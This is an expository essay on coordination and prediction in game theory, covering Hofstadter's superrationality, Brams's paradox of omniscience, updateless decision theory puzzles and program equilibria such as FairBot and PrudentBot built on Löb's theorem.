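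Reasoning alike is a handicap when players need to act differently. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire offers each of twenty people a billion dollars for being the only one to reply. If all twenty reason their way to the same act, nobody wins. The best they can do is each reply with probability 1/20, say by rolling a twenty-sided die. The probability that exactly one person replies is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning. A player whose roll means she shouldn't reply will be tempted to reply anyway. Hofstadter answers that somebody who gives in never really decided to abide by the die. He is evaluating the whole policy, an approach later used in updateless decision theory.

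A focal point would do much better than dice. If the twenty had a list of their names and all expected the first person on it to reply, somebody would win every time. The trillionaire's rules prevent this, because he withdraws the offer if anyone tries to find out who the others are.

The mathematician Bob Wolf, one of the defectors, invented a game closer to Schelling's. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Everyone pushing and everyone refraining are both equilibria. Hofstadter said he would refrain without hesitation, and Wolf said he would push, even if the other players were logicians.

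Refraining is worth more than $100 only if the probability that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 89% likely to refrain. Hofstadter saw that the players' similarity can undermine their confidence that the others will refrain. A player who notices herself wavering slightly has to assume that the others are wavering too, which gives her more reason to waver, and she may end up pushing. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever players would be more prone to it than slow ones.

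### The paradox of omniscience

Brams (1983, reissued 2007), in *Superior Beings*, asked how a being with powers like God's would fare in games against ordinary people. One of his games is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or drive on. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the ordinary driver's first:

| | Omniscient driver swerves | Omniscient driver drives on |
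|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ordinary driver drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In each of the two equilibria where neither driver randomises, one swerves and the other drives on. An omniscient driver foresees what the ordinary driver will do and makes the best reply, so he swerves if she drives on. An ordinary driver who knows this can safely drive on. She then gets her best outcome, and the omniscient driver gets his second worst.

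In his chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams says the paradox arises only if one player is omniscient and the opponent knows it. He counted 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. Six of them, including Chicken, are vulnerable to the paradox.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) consider a predictor who is right with probability *p* and always acts on the prediction. With the ranks in Chicken as payoffs, driving on is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to the ordinary driver and swerving is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so she should drive on whenever *p* is above 1/2. The threshold is higher if a crash is worse for her. If a crash is worth −20 to her instead of 1, she should drive on only if the predictor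 is right more than 92% of the time.

In other games, being a good predictor is an advantage. Brams and Kilgour's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which people often describe as a game of Chicken. They argue that the United States ranked the outcomes differently. It preferred an air strike if the Soviet Union kept its missiles in Cuba, but preferred a mere blockade if the missiles were on their way out:

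| | United States blockades | United States bombs |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union withdraws missiles** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Soviet Union keeps missiles** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

Without prediction, at least one side would want to change its choice in every cell. If the Soviet leaders expect the Americans to predict them with accuracy *p*, withdrawing is worth 2 + *p* to them and keeping the missiles is worth 4 − 3*p*. Withdrawing is better if *p* is above 1/2, and both sides then usually get their second-best outcome. As an account of the crisis, this depends on rankings that Brams and Kilgour inferred partly from remarks by the Kennedys, but it is a useful contrast with Chicken.

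All six games vulnerable to the paradox have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Prediction determines which one the players reach, as it did when Bob was sure to follow Alice to her café. Brams and Kilgour's general rule is that the predicted player plays her part in the equilibrium with the highest payoff for her. The players don't need a focal point, but the predictor has to accept whatever the other player chooses.

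Brams proposed to resolve the paradox by letting the players move and countermove after their first choices, so that they have to look further ahead. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, denies that the paradox has any resolution in normal games. Brams's remedy seems to replace the game with a different one. A player is still at a disadvantage if they get only one choice and everyone knows that they are omniscient and will make the best reply.

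### The regress of conditional choices

Brams's ordinary driver knows that the other driver will make the best reply to whatever she does, and Hofstadter's superrational player knows that the others will do as she does, so each can work out any other player's choice from her own. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) admitted that his theory, a forerunner of FDT, worked only in cases like these.

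Some problems, such as Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, specify how the other player will respond. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver who can read faces accurately finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert. He will take her to town only if she would actually pay him $100 when they get there. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents of the same kind, symmetry determines how the other will respond.

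Without the symmetry, the players face a regress. If Bob will cooperate whatever Alice does, she earns more by defecting, so she wants to cooperate only if he will match her choice. Bob wants the same assurance about her. Neither can settle the question first, because whether Bob will match Alice depends on whether he thinks she will match him, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on.

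Symmetry lets Alice and Bob skip all this. Alice notices that Bob faces the same problem and reasons about it in the same way, so she can rule out the two outcomes in which they act differently and only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

Two commenters objected to the use of symmetry. One said that if such reasoning is allowed, nobody needs a new decision theory to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply was that a decision theory has to allow a player to use a proof that two computations have the same output, and CDT doesn't. The other commenter said that two identical strategies needn't produce identical behaviour, just as two fair coins needn't land the same way up. This is correct but doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players have no reason to randomise. With Hofstadter's payoffs, if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1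 + 3*p* − *p*² per game, which is highest when *p* is 1.

The second objection matters more when Alice prefers the north café and Bob the south. Their positions are symmetric, since each can insist on their favourite or give way. If both insist or both give way, they go to different cafés. Suppose each insists with probability *q*. With the same payoffs of 2 and 1 as before, each expects 3*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 0.75. Either would do better by always meeting at the other's favourite. A focal point that favoured one café would help them both because it breaks the symmetry between them.

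Yudkowsky was asking about a harder case, in which many agents have different options and each wants its choice to depend on how the others' choices depend on its own. Such agents may have no mirror images. He knew of no general way to resolve this regress, though researchers later built formal models in which some conditions of this kind do resolve.

An agent must also be able to recognise a player who reasons as she does. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how an agent would spot her own algorithm if the opponent's version were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. They also consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. It is clear how she should reason about him, but hard to specify a general method that would lead her to reason that way. To consider an act she won't take,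 an agent has to imagine her algorithm giving an output that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory account of what this would imply for other algorithms that resemble hers.

The hope is that a focal point will let the players stop the regress at the same place. If mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to both, Alice can ask whether Bob will do his part and ignore the rest of his conditions. Schelling's negotiators settle on a round number or a river for much the same reason. They need only one such place, though, and it has to be an outcome they would stick to.

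Yudkowsky's post contains a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson that fails the last test. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the excluded four an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six in the new group gain. Another group can overturn that division in the same way, and so on forever. One commenter suspected that ten equal shares would win if bargaining took time or effort. Equal shares stand out, but any six agents can still raise their shares from a tenth to a sixth by voting together. The game has no stable outcomes for a focal point to help the agents choose among.

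### Two copies that have to differ

In 2010 Wei Dai found a simpler problem that his original version of updateless decision theory couldn't solve. Someone has copied an agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees only its own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

In the original version of UDT, an agent who has seen the number 1 asks what would follow from answering A to that number. She might conclude that the other copy would also answer A and, by symmetry, that it would answer B if she did. Both options then seem worthless. Or she might conclude that the other copy would give the opposite answer to hers. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so she may as well choose A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

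Dai's solution was to have the agent set its number aside and compare whole policies. There are four:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever comes first on the list. Both copies run the same program, so they have the same list and the same rule. They both pick the third policy, and when each looks at its number, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

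Some readers thought the problem trivial, because a person can see what to do. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an agent could find the answer using only the logical connection between the copies. It couldn't, so the tie-break had to come from somewhere else. To a person, giving A to 1 and B to 2 probably stands out because it keeps both pairs in their usual order. That makes it a focal point, and the list serves the same purpose for the copies.

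The list can fail when different people build the agents, because they may order the policies differently. Suppose one agent lists them as in the table, the other lists them in reverse, and each takes the first of the best policies. The first agent, numbered 1, adopts the third policy and chooses A. The second, numbered 2, adopts the fourth and also chooses A. They get nothing, although two agents tossing coins would have averaged $5 each. The payoffs give a programmer no reason to prefer one order over another. In one formal version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent takes the first policy it can prove leads to the best achievable outcome, so the order of its search breaks any tie.

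In another discussion of the problem, one participant argued that a few reasonable conditions on how the agent thinks about its copy rule out all but the winning answers, and that alphabetical order could then decide between them. A critic replied that the agent must reason in a way that suits every game, and that its designer can't adjust that reasoning to get the right result in this one. Alphabetical order would meet this requirement if every designer used it. Treutlein and colleagues later proved, similarly, that agents trained separately can coordinate if all their trainers use the same tie-breaking function.

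Dai himself was more pessimistic. Decision theorists had hoped that agents with different programs and aims would reach a fair outcome by reasoning about the logical connections between them. Dai thought this might be unachievable if such reasoning isn't enough even for two copies with the same aims. He suggested that designers might instead have to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then work out how to get the agents to join.

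In discussions of such problems, people began to use the phrase "Schelling point" in a sense that nobody had defined. One LessWrong contributor applied it to agents whose algorithms are related to one another. When another contributor couldn't see what technical meaning the phrase had there, the first conceded that "there almost certainly isn't one". He had thought he was using a standard term, and allowed that somebody could accuse him of dressing up a naive intuition.

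The other contributor then suggested a meaning. Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma might each prove that its own algorithm is equivalent to the same third algorithm. They would then know that they will decide alike, so both would cooperate. The third algorithm could be seen as a focal point that both agents want to reach. The first contributor replied that there may be several such points, and that the agents' uncertainty about logic could be hard to handle.

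In his reply, he identifies the weakness in this proposal. A loose description such as "picks whatever looks best" fits almost any agent but doesn't determine what it will do, while a detailed one may fit only one of the two agents. The agents have to find the same description somewhere between these extremes. Gauthier's travellers had a similar problem, since each could redescribe the two trains without being sure which description the other would use.

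### The demand game

In Dai's problem, the two copies have the same abilities. Soares and Fallenstein report a game, described by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011, where one player can predict far better than the other. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the human completely.

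The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So he writes 9, and the agent writes 1. Writing 10 would be riskier, since the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose a number low enough for him to be paid.

In Slepnev's game, every pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, so there are eleven ways to divide the whole sum. Most of Schelling's respondents claimed half in a similar task, but Slepnev's players end up with a very unequal split, and the one who can predict gets the small share. Soares and Fallenstein say the human player seems to hold an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power should harm an agent.

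*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015) shrinks the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3. If the players consider only 1 and 2, the payoffs are:

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writes 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Human writes 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A commenter pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who knows that the other will write 2 should write 1. This is in effect Brams's paradox again. The main difference from Chicken is that a player who writes 1 doesn't care what the other writes.

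The human can still exploit a predictor that makes mistakes. If the agent is right with probability *p*, writing 2 is worth 2*p* to him and writing 1 is worth 1, so he should write 2 whenever *p* is above 1/2. In the larger game, suppose he is choosing between 9 and 5, and the agent always writes 10 minus its forecast. Writing 5 always gets him $5, while writing 9 is worth 9*p*, which is more if the agent is right at least 56% of the time.

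The commenters disagreed about where the human's advantage comes from. One said that the human had made no binding commitment, only a move. Another answered that being predictable has the same effect as a commitment, because the agent then sees no chance that he will write a lower number. He could get the same result by showing the agent his number and leaving the room. A third pointed out that the human also correctly predicts the agent. He can't simulate it, but he knows that it will make the best reply to whatever he writes, and that is enough to predict it.

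Slepnev's game is related to "agent simulates predictor", Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. Whatever she finds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the box empty. She would have done better to choose a policy before running the simulation.

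Two formal models show that the outcome depends on whether the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor or can search through longer proofs. In the first, the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, but it can only search through proofs up to a certain length. It takes one box and gets the million. The second model swaps these abilities, so the agent can search without limit but has weaker axioms. It takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, though one might defend its choice because it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is even consistent.

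In the demand game, the natural focal point is $5 each. It could protect the agent if its policy were to write 5 in reply to any demand above 5. A human who knew this would write 5, because writing 9 would get him nothing. Both players have to treat the equal split as the point where the agent stops giving way, and the human has to know that the agent will stop there. If he still believes that it gives way to everyone, he writes 9, the agent writes 5, and they get nothing. One commenter suggested that the agent could change itself to always write 9. They would still get nothing if the human had already settled on 9, and the change would start a race to commit.

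### Predictors with unknown rules

Slepnev's human knows what sort of agent he is facing, but a commenter on LessWrong described a problem for agents who don't know which predictors they will meet. Omega is the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem. A second being, Upsilon, offers a similar pair of boxes but may put $2,000,000 in the opaque one. It does so only for people who would take one box from Upsilon and two from Omega, so nobody can win the large prize from both.

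The best disposition depends on how likely the agent is to meet each being. Suppose she will meet Omega with probability *q*, and otherwise Upsilon. If she is disposed to take one box from Omega, she gets $1,000,000 if she meets Omega, or $1,000 if she meets Upsilon and takes both of its boxes. If she is disposed to take both boxes from Omega, she gets $1,000 from Omega or $2,000,000 from Upsilon. One-boxing with Omega is better if *q* is above about two-thirds.

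A defender of one-boxing replied that somebody who has met Omega knows that Omega exists, while Upsilon judges people on what they would have done in a situation they never faced. He also thought the strange predictors would cancel out, since for every Upsilon there could be another being that rewards the opposite. The original commenter insisted the agent has to weigh the two beings by the probabilities she had before meeting either, which is the updateless approach. He said others had made a similar argument for cancelling and neither side had persuaded the other. The argument for cancelling is plausible when nobody has evidence about such beings, but it is much weaker for predictors that have something to gain.

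A later comment describes three predictors with clearer motives, all based on Parfit's Hitchhiker. Alpha strands people in the desert on purpose and then offers to save them in return for a tenth of their income every year. Beta makes the same offer to people who have got lost by accident. Gamma is kind and rescues for free anyone who is incapable of committing to pay, but demands payment from those who can commit, and leaves them to die if they refuse. If the predictors read people accurately, this is what happens:

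| | Agent disposed to pay | Agent unable to commit to paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha** | Alpha strands her, and she pays | Alpha leaves her alone |
| **Beta** | Beta rescues her, and she pays | Beta leaves her to die |
| **Gamma** | Gamma rescues her, and she pays | Gamma rescues her for free |

An agent who follows FDT will normally be disposed to pay, and one who follows CDT won't. The FDT agent does better only with Beta. The commenter leaned towards CDT, arguing that if accurate predictors exist, an agent is more likely to be stranded deliberately than to get lost. But the stakes matter as well as the frequencies. Suppose dying is 50 times as bad as paying. The agent who pays loses 1 in every encounter, while the agent who can't commit to paying loses 50 with Beta and nothing with the others. Being disposed to pay is then better unless Alpha and Gamma together are more than 49 times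 as common as Beta.

An FDT agent who knew she was facing Alpha would refuse to pay, and Alpha would have no reason to strand her. Alpha therefore tries to look like Beta. Agents who fear Alpha or hope for Gamma have a reason to look as if they couldn't commit, but if they succeed, Beta can no longer tell who would pay and may abandon people it would have saved. The discussion then turned to whether any disposition is best in every situation. One participant remarked that for every decision theory there could be a predictor that destroys its followers. The participant who had proposed the three predictors agreed, but thought the useful question was which predictors an agent is likely to actually meet.

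A focal point adds nothing to that calculation if the predictors' rules are fixed, because the agent needs to know how common each rule is, and a prominent rule may not be common. A focal point could help if the predictors choose their rules according to what they expect of agents. Beta earns money only from travellers who pay, and lost travellers survive only if Beta rescues those who would pay. "Rescue people who will pay" and "pay if rescued" fit together so obviously that both sides might adopt them without discussion. But Alpha can see the same pairing, and it gains more by stranding travellers when more of them are disposed to pay.

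## Games between players who can read or simulate each other, 2004 to 2026

If Alice wants her choice to depend on Bob's, and Bob wants his to depend on hers, it isn't obvious that any pair of choices satisfies them both. Computer scientists have made the problem exact by letting each player submit a program that can read the other's program. The endless regress of each player's expectations about the other then becomes a question about what the two programs do when they run, which can often be answered with a proof.

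### Programs that compare themselves

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from an ordinary game, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alice defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob each submit a program that takes the text of the other program as input and outputs an action for its player. This creates a new game in which the options are programs instead of actions, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

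Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this analysis takes the standpoint of the people who submit the programs. Standard game theory applies to those people but doesn't explain how a program should itself reason about an opponent.

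Tennenholtz also proved that every combination of strategies, randomised or not, that gives each player at least her threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. A player's threat point is the best payoff she can get when the others choose their strategies to keep her payoff as low as possible. The program that achieves this lists the target strategies and the punishments. If all the submitted texts are identical, it plays its part of the target. If one player's text differs, it plays its part of the punishment that holds that player to her threat point.

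Theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. They make cooperation possible, but they also allow many other equilibria, some of them lopsided. In the game above, each player's threat point is 1. If Alice cooperates with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, their average payoffs are 1 − *p* + 3*q* for her and 1 − *q* + 3*p* for him, and every pair of probabilities that gives both of them at least 1 is an equilibrium. In one of these, Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates a third of the time. She averages about 3.67, while he averages 1, the same as he would get if both defected.

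A second weakness is that the texts must match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both would rather see all the money go to fighting global warming than have each fund clean the streets of its own town, but each is tempted to leave the donating to the other. If AI systems manage the funds, their code will probably differ, because each system has to deal with its own fund's causes. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies would then defect against each other, as they would if one had an extra comment or was written in another programming language. The precise wording is a label in the same sense as the name of a café, so designers who can't talk to each other would need a focal text.

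### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

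When FairBot plays FairBot, the two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is harder to see because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

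The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. For two FairBots, possibly with different code, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose P had a proof. Then each program could find a proof that the other cooperates.
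3. By its own code, each program would then cooperate, so P would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 use only the programs' code, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem justifies the last step, which can look circular, by using a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L has a proof, then P is true". If L had a proof, the system could check it and so prove that L has one. Combining that result with L would give a proof of P, and by assumption P would then be true. The system has therefore proved that if L has a proof, P is true. This is what L states, so L has a proof, and so does P.

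Mutual defection also seems consistent with FairBot's rule. Barasz and colleagues explain that the rule's form determines which outcome occurs, because the program needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite form cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives further cases in which programs behave unexpectedly and leaves ten problems open.

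One of these questions was what FairBot, with a limit on the length of its proofs, does against its opposite. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered it for a specific formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and its opposite cooperates.

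A real program must limit the length of the proofs it considers, since it can't search through infinitely many. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and used it to show that any two programs in a certain class cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if they have different designs and are written in different languages. Roughly, a program belongs to the class if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent does, with some allowance for the length of the opponent's code.

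FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and FairBot, but not with unconditional cooperators.

PrudentBot has to look for the second proof in a stronger formal system. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that such a program cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the program cooperates, so a system that showed it contained no such proof would also show that it was consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The stronger system can show that the weaker one contains no such proof because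 it has the weaker one's consistency as an extra axiom. It can therefore be harder to prove that a program will defect than to prove that it will cooperate.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible in practice. It is often easier to run the opponent's program, but two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet with ε set at 1%, the chain of programs running one another is 100 long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and each of the others copies the one it ran, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat,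 the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

A program that always defects would gain only when its opponent cooperates outright. With the payoffs above, it would average 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when ε is below 2/3.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asked what happens when designers choose different methods. He considered FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program and a fourth program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Any two of the four cooperate, provided that PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's occasional cooperation with defectors. FairBot, for instance, can prove that the simulating program will cooperate if FairBot does, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. The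 program that looks for exact copies cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that programs with different designs can recognise each other as cooperative, although in the Prisoner's Dilemma all the designers were aiming for the same outcome.

Games with three players are harder because a program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, sets off an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations for each one it runs. The number can grow without end when ε is below 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which step of an imaginary repeated game it is on, and simulates the others only at earlier steps. Such programs are robust and can sustain any feasible payoffs above the players' threat points,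 which again leaves the players with a vast range of equilibria to choose from. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Two programs that insist on different cafés

In the café game in which Alice prefers the north and Bob the south, suppose that each player can also stay at home, which is worth 0.5 whatever the other does. The other payoffs are as before: 2 for meeting at one's favourite café, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite and 0 for going to a café alone. Here are two programs in the style of FairBot:

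- **North-only.** Look for a proof that the other program goes north when it meets this one. If there is one, go north. Otherwise, stay at home.
- **South-only.** Look for a proof that the other program goes south when it meets this one. If there is one, go south. Otherwise, stay at home.

Two copies of North-only meet in the north, by Löb's theorem, and two copies of South-only meet in the south. If Alice submits North-only and Bob submits South-only, both stay at home. Bob's program searches for a proof that Alice's will go south, but hers never does, so the search fails. Her program's search for a proof that his will go north fails for the same reason.

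| | Bob submits North-only | Bob submits South-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice submits North-only** | 2, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice submits South-only** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 |

Each program has the other's full code and infers only true things from it, yet each player gets at least 0.5 less than they would by meeting at either café. Alice would have submitted South-only if she had foreseen Bob's program, and Bob would have submitted North-only if he had foreseen hers. If both made these changes, they would stay at home again.

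Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains a program equilibrium, however much or little the programs can observe about each other. The players can reach it by submitting programs that ignore their input and take the equilibrium actions. Both cafés therefore remain equilibria at every level of transparency, and proving that the outcome is unique would require a further assumption about which programs the players submit.

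Two programs can fail to meet even if one is willing to give way, because the other must be able to verify that willingness. Suppose Alice's program first looks for a proof that Bob's goes north, and goes north if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof that Bob's goes south, and goes south if it finds one. If both searches fail, it stays at home. This program meets North-only in the north, but when it is paired with South-only, both stay at home. South-only needs a proof that Alice's program will go south, which happens only if its first search fails. As in PrudentBot's case, the formal system can't prove that a search fails without assuming its own consistency. The two programs would meet in the south if South-only looked for its proof in the stronger system.

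Limits on proof length don't clearly help. Duclaux and colleagues trace several unresolved pairings of programs to an open question about the minimum length of a proof that a search has failed.

Simulating programs do a little better here. Suppose Alice's program goes north outright 1% of the time and otherwise copies a simulation of Bob's, while his goes south outright 1% of the time and otherwise copies a simulation of hers. Each then goes to either café about half the time, independently of the other, so they meet half the time and average 0.75 each. If the programs shared random numbers, they would never meet, because each would go where the other had gone one step earlier and they would keep swapping cafés. In either case, Bob can do better by submitting "always go south", which averages him 1.98 against a program that copies him 99% of the time. Alice can likewise gain by submitting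 "always go north", but if both do this, each goes to a café alone.

### Predictors inside an ordinary game

Several other models keep the players as they are and add prediction to the game itself. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* does this for Newcomb's problem. If an agent decides by tossing a coin, the predictor might learn the odds, the result of a separate toss with the same odds, or the result of the actual toss. The post recommends the separate toss, because the forecast is then just another occasion on which the agent decides, and the predictor can be removed from the model.

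In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart. In the rewritten problem, the agent's information set contains two points. At one, her choice determines whether the opaque box is full, and at the other, it determines which boxes she takes. Her expected winnings are the same as with a perfect predictor, so she should always one-box. In the version with two transparent boxes, she sees both boxes full at the extra point.

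The choice among the three kinds of forecast matters more in games of conflict. Holmes still escapes half the time if Moriarty can foresee only a separate toss of Holmes's coin, but tossing the coin doesn't help him if Moriarty can foresee the actual toss. The rewriting works only for a predictor with a fixed rule, because a predictor with aims of its own still has a choice to make, and the game therefore still has two players.

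Kovařík and colleagues keep the second player and let one of the two pay to simulate the other, as Alice could with Bobble's system. They assume the simulator learns the other player's exact action, which is the strongest kind of forecast. The price of simulating strongly affects equilibrium selection. If somebody subsidises the simulation, the simulator always uses it, and the other player can in effect choose first, as Alice could when Bob was sure to follow her to her café. In Myerson's island game, this removes the equilibrium in which everyone is aggressive, because a player has no reason to be aggressive if he knows the other will foresee his friendliness and return it.

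Every equilibrium without randomisation survives, whether simulation is free or lowers the simulator's payoff. A player who already expects the other to go north learns nothing by simulating him, so she has no reason to accept a lower payoff to do it. A small reduction in payoff is therefore enough to make both cafés possible outcomes again.

Simulation can also destroy cooperation. In another of their examples, two people are deciding whether to start a business together. If they do, one of them will protect his profits with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other has almost no chance of guessing it, so they go ahead. If she can simulate him cheaply, he knows she will learn the password and steal the money, so he refuses to join.

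Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass describe "translucent" players, who are neither opaque nor fully readable. In Kovařík and colleagues' summary, each player tentatively settles on a strategy, and if she departs from it, the other player may notice before acting. Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and a player who notices a planned defection will defect too. If Bob notices with probability *d*, defecting is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* to Alice, and cooperating is worth 3. She should cooperate if *d* is at least 1/3.

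Translucency helps Alice and Bob less in the café game. Suppose both intend to go north, and Bob considers switching to the south. If Alice would follow him whenever she noticed, switching is worth 2*d* to him and keeping to the plan 1, so he should switch if *d* is above 1/2. By the same reasoning, Alice would abandon a plan to meet in the south. If each would stick to the plan even after noticing the other switch, neither gains by switching, and both plans are stable. The result depends on how each player expects the other to react, which is the kind of expectation a focal point is supposed to explain.

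### Equilibria that assume dependence

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn changed the definition of equilibrium instead of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's strategy as fixed. Spohn's dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all players' actions. Any action a player might take must maximize her expected payoff, where the probabilities of the others' actions are conditional on her own. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players almost certainly cooperate, but if one did defect, the other would almost certainly defect too. The expected payoff is then about 3 for cooperating and about 1 for defecting. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the limit as the probability of defection goes to zero.

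Every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too, and so are both café meetings. Spohn's definition shows that players can coherently treat their choices as dependent on each other, but it takes the pattern of dependence as given.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, reach a unique solution by assuming much more. Their players take turns, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Each player is also a one-boxer, meaning she assumes the others would have foreseen any move she might make. All of this is common knowledge, and so is the solution of the game. The theory eliminates any outcome that an earlier player would have moved to prevent if she had foreseen it. Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives, and that no other outcome is better for everybody.

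In one of their examples, Peter decides whether to make a deal with Mary. If he refuses, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can honour the deal, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In the usual analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses. With perfect prediction, cheating can't be the solution, because Peter would have foreseen it and refused. Mary's only way to be trusted is to honour the deal, so they get 1 each. A causal decision theorist will object, as in Newcomb's problem, that Peter has already moved when Mary decides. Fourny and colleagues avoid that dispute by stipulating that both players are one-boxers.

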